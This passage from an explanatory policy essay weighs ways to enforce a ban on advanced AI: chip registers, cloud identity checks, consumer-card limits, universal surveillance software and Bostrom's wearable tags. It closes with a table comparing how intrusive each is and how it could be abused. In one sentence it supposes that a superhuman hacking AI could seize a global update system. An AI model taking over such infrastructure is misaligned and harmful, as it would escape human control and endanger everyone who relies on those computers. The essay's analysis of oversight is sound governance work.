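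The charity's argument would be weaker for AI. Child abuse images are common enough that scanning finds many real cases, and companies can match known images fairly reliably. A scanner for banned AI work would have to detect something extremely rare and new. That is more like detecting grooming, which the scientists consider unreliable.

### What if the program itself fails?

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers crashed, which Microsoft said was less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's software had deep access to the operating system, so the error stopped the whole computer, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated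 that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft.

A compulsory program would run on two billion computers, about 235 times as many as crashed that day. Many of them would be home computers, whose failure does less damage than an airline's, and the authorities could limit the damage from mistakes by sending each update to a few machines first. That precaution would do less against a deliberate attack. Anyone who gained control of the update system could spy on or disable most of the world's computers, which would make it a valuable target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. People who fear an AI that is better at hacking than any human would also be building a system that such an AI could try to take over.

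### What have courts allowed?

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a government may intercept communications in bulk if an independent body approves the operation beforehand and others can review it afterwards, but it found Britain's safeguards inadequate. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it considered a law that made messaging services store everyone's messages and help the security services decrypt them. The court found this disproportionate, partly because weakening encryption to read a few suspects' messages would weaken it for everybody.

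In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer. It ruled that the state may secretly infiltrate a computer only with a judge's approval and evidence of a concrete danger to something as important as human life. Surveillance software on everyone's computer would be installed without any such evidence.

These rulings do not bind the United States or China, and judges might decide differently if they believed that all of humanity was in danger. A government would still have to explain why milder measures were not enough. A narrower Indian law makes this test explicit. It lets authorities order a messaging service to identify who first sent a message, but only if no less intrusive method would work. As long as dangerous AI needs thousands of chips, counting the chips is less intrusive than monitoring personal computers.

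### Bostrom's case for watching everybody

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument that universal surveillance might one day be justified. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been useful or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anybody could have made a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and an electric current. Among billions of people, some would certainly have done it, and arresting them afterwards would have been too late to save the cities they destroyed.

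Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. At present, police cannot reliably prevent secret crimes by individuals or small groups, no world authority can stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will usually be willing to do terrible damage.

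If a single person could do that much harm, the remaining options would be to stop the technology from spreading or to watch everyone closely enough to intervene in time. The wearable "freedom tag" that critics of an AI pause like to cite is meant for that kind of monitoring. Bostrom says that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's output. At $140 each, monitoring today's population would cost a little over $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about what falling prices might make possible, so it is weak evidence of what the system would cost.

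He does not recommend building it now. He warns that a system ready for a dictator to use is dangerous even if nobody intends to use it that way. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and giving each official only the information she needs.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Bostrom, argued in the essay "Against Longtermism" (2021) that such ideas show the danger of putting humanity's long-term potential above nearly everything else. If the future is valuable enough, almost any loss of liberty today can seem justified. The economist Bryan Caplan raised a related worry in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Past totalitarian governments ended partly because they had foreign rivals and trouble replacing their leaders. A world government with better surveillance might have neither problem, so Caplan counted it among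 the global catastrophes to avoid. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

Caplan's worry seems the more serious of the two, because it compares one catastrophe with another instead of rejecting such comparisons. But even if both objections fail, Bostrom's argument gives little support to surveillance software for the AI of 2026. He proposes intensive policing for technologies that let an individual cause devastation, and stronger global governance for those that only powerful organisations can misuse. As long as training a leading model takes 100,000 chips, an agreement between governments fits the problem better. His case for surveillance would apply if someone discovered how to build superintelligence on a laptop, but by then the software might be too late to help.

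### Narrower controls on gaming cards and rented chips

Governments could reduce the risk from consumer hardware without reading anyone's files, for example by requiring shops and wholesalers to report large orders of gaming cards. Forty-one RTX 5090s are enough to exceed the MIRI draft's memory limit. If the rule covered orders of ten or more, a buyer could avoid it by splitting the 41 cards into five smaller orders.

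The United States has tried to control small purchases of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals turn into methamphetamine. Since 2006, buyers have had to show identification and sign a logbook, and the law limits how much each person may buy. Police found far fewer drug laboratories at first, but the number rose again, partly because criminals paid many people to buy small amounts. A register of gaming cards could make this harder by adding up each person's purchases, but it would record the names of ordinary gamers. Reporting only bulk orders would be less effective but would not record those names. Neither method would do much about second-hand cards.

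Someone could rent chips from a cloud company instead of buying them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. A cloud company should notice a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s, or roughly $700,000 at an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour. But a customer could divide the run among twenty companies, and each would see only 14,000 chip-hours, which is what sixteen H100s provide in about five weeks. To find the total, the companies would have to share customer records with one another or with a central authority, and they would still miss someone who used twenty stolen identities.

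Some of these checks already exist for AI chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and to prove that those customers do the same with their own customers. Chipmakers must also vouch for physical security where the chips are used and have an independent laboratory test the chips' performance. The rules came with a policy of selling some chips to China, and Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, does not remember hearing about them at the time. He notes that banks have long made similar checks on ordinary payments.

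Plan A would leave consumer hardware alone unless production seemed likely to roughly double. Governments could then introduce cap-and-trade, fixing the total computing power that manufacturers may sell and letting them trade permits for it. Alexander says buyers would effectively pay a tax but would not need a licence. The plan also uses permits to limit the growth of AI computing power, and the money from those permits would fund a payment to every citizen, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed one of its authors.

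A cap like this would reveal nothing about anyone's activity. It would protect mainly against a project that needed a large share of the world's computers, such as the 5–10% that Plan A estimates for a leading model. It would do little to enforce the MIRI draft's much lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which fewer than a million ordinary devices might reach together. A few dozen people with rooms full of gaming cards could still buy permits like everyone else.

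Redesigning consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI would be better than surveillance software, if it worked. Plan A would allow unlimited sales of such chips. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that halved their own speed when they detected cryptocurrency mining. It accidentally released a software update that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 miners had found a way to restore full speed. AI training would be harder to separate from games than mining was, because games now use the same kind of arithmetic as AI training.

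Designers might do better to limit how quickly gaming cards can exchange data with each other, since an ordinary player uses only one. Nvidia left a fast connector for linking cards off the gaming cards it launched in 2022. Such limits would hamper anyone trying to train a large model on many cards, but would not affect cards people already own.

### What the ban would reveal without any spyware

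A ban based on chips would still give governments a lot of power. Alexander compares Plan A's rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. He expects these rules to move the AI chip industry from about the 50th percentile to about the 95th among American industries in how annoying it is to work in. His own guess was the 75th, but a chip expert he consulted said the 95th. Most people have never noticed how governments regulate Xanax factories, and he thinks most would not notice the chip rules either.

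His comparison works for making and selling chips, but inspectors at a data centre that runs chatbots might learn what its users are thinking about, which they would not learn at a medicine factory. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that inspectors would have physical access to nearly all use of AI, in readable form. The plan would also stop companies from releasing advanced new models for people to run at home, so users would have to rely on the monitored machines. If people came to use AI for business, engineering and politics, a government that abused this access could watch almost everything important.

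Plan A would protect some consumers by having AI companies immediately delete their questions and answers, a policy known as zero data retention. By the critic's account, this guarantee would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Up to 100 million more would have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. The full guarantee would therefore apply to about a millionth of the total. The critic also found little in the plan to stop either government from dropping the protection later.

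One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on releasing models. He argued that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He may be right about the alternatives, but that is a reason to strengthen the plan's privacy rules. If the plan can work with far more private use, it should allow that use from the start.

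AI companies already monitor some conversations. Alexander describes a case in which about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who had written about gun violence. The company's leaders decided against it, and months later the user killed eight people in Canada. A treaty could give governments more direct access to this existing monitoring.

Plan A would also eventually give both the United States and China the ability to halt the chips in any data centre. This ability is meant to deter cheating, but either government could threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute, and a hacker might learn to use it too.

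Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse centralised data centres, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, public information about how officials use them, and joint control by several countries. Joint control would help restrain a single government, but it would help less if two governments both wanted to watch their own citizens. So officials should also have to delete data by a fixed date, and ordinary courts should be able to punish them for using it for any purpose other than verifying the ban.

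The main options intrude on very different groups of people:

| Option | People affected | What others would see | What it could catch | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Locations, serial numbers, buildings | False declarations and missing chips | Industrial or military spying |
| Sales records and factory checks | Chipmakers, suppliers and buyers | Production, orders and shipments | Diverted chips and secret bulk purchases | Stealing trade secrets or denying chips to political opponents |
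| Satellites and electricity records | Owners of large buildings | Cooling equipment, heat and power use | Large undeclared sites | Choosing military targets |
| Location verification | Owners of data-centre chips | Rough location, and sometimes how busy the chips are | Smuggling between distant countries | Adding spying functions through an update |
| Power meters and limits on connections | Data-centre operators | Power patterns and cabling | Large training runs | Inferring a company's secrets |
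| Re-running declared work | Data-centre operators and users of online AI | Samples of models, questions and answers | False records of what chips did | Reading private conversations |
| Interviews and auditors | Thousands of AI researchers | Jobs, research plans and work computers | Some banned research | Censorship and political repression |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff of AI projects | What colleagues choose to report | Secret projects of almost any size | False accusations |
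| Remote off-switches | Data-centre operators and everyone who relies on them | Little beyond the state of the chips | Open violations, which they could stop | Economic blackmail |
| Reports of bulk purchases | Buyers of many gaming cards | Names, addresses and quantities | Careless owners of large collections | Harassing legitimate buyers |
| Identity checks for cloud customers | People and firms that rent AI chips | Identity, payments and amount of computation | Large rented training runs | Tracking businesses and activists |
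| Cap-and-trade or redesigned consumer chips | Everyone who buys a new device, through price or design | Manufacturers' sales | Nobody directly, but pooling becomes harder | Favouring certain manufacturers |
| Surveillance software | Nearly everyone with a computer | Programs, files and possibly messages | Careless home users and some pooled projects | Mass political surveillance, or sabotage through one update |
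| Bostrom's wearable tags | Everyone | Nearly everything people do and say | Most individual violators, if the system worked | Lasting totalitarian rule |
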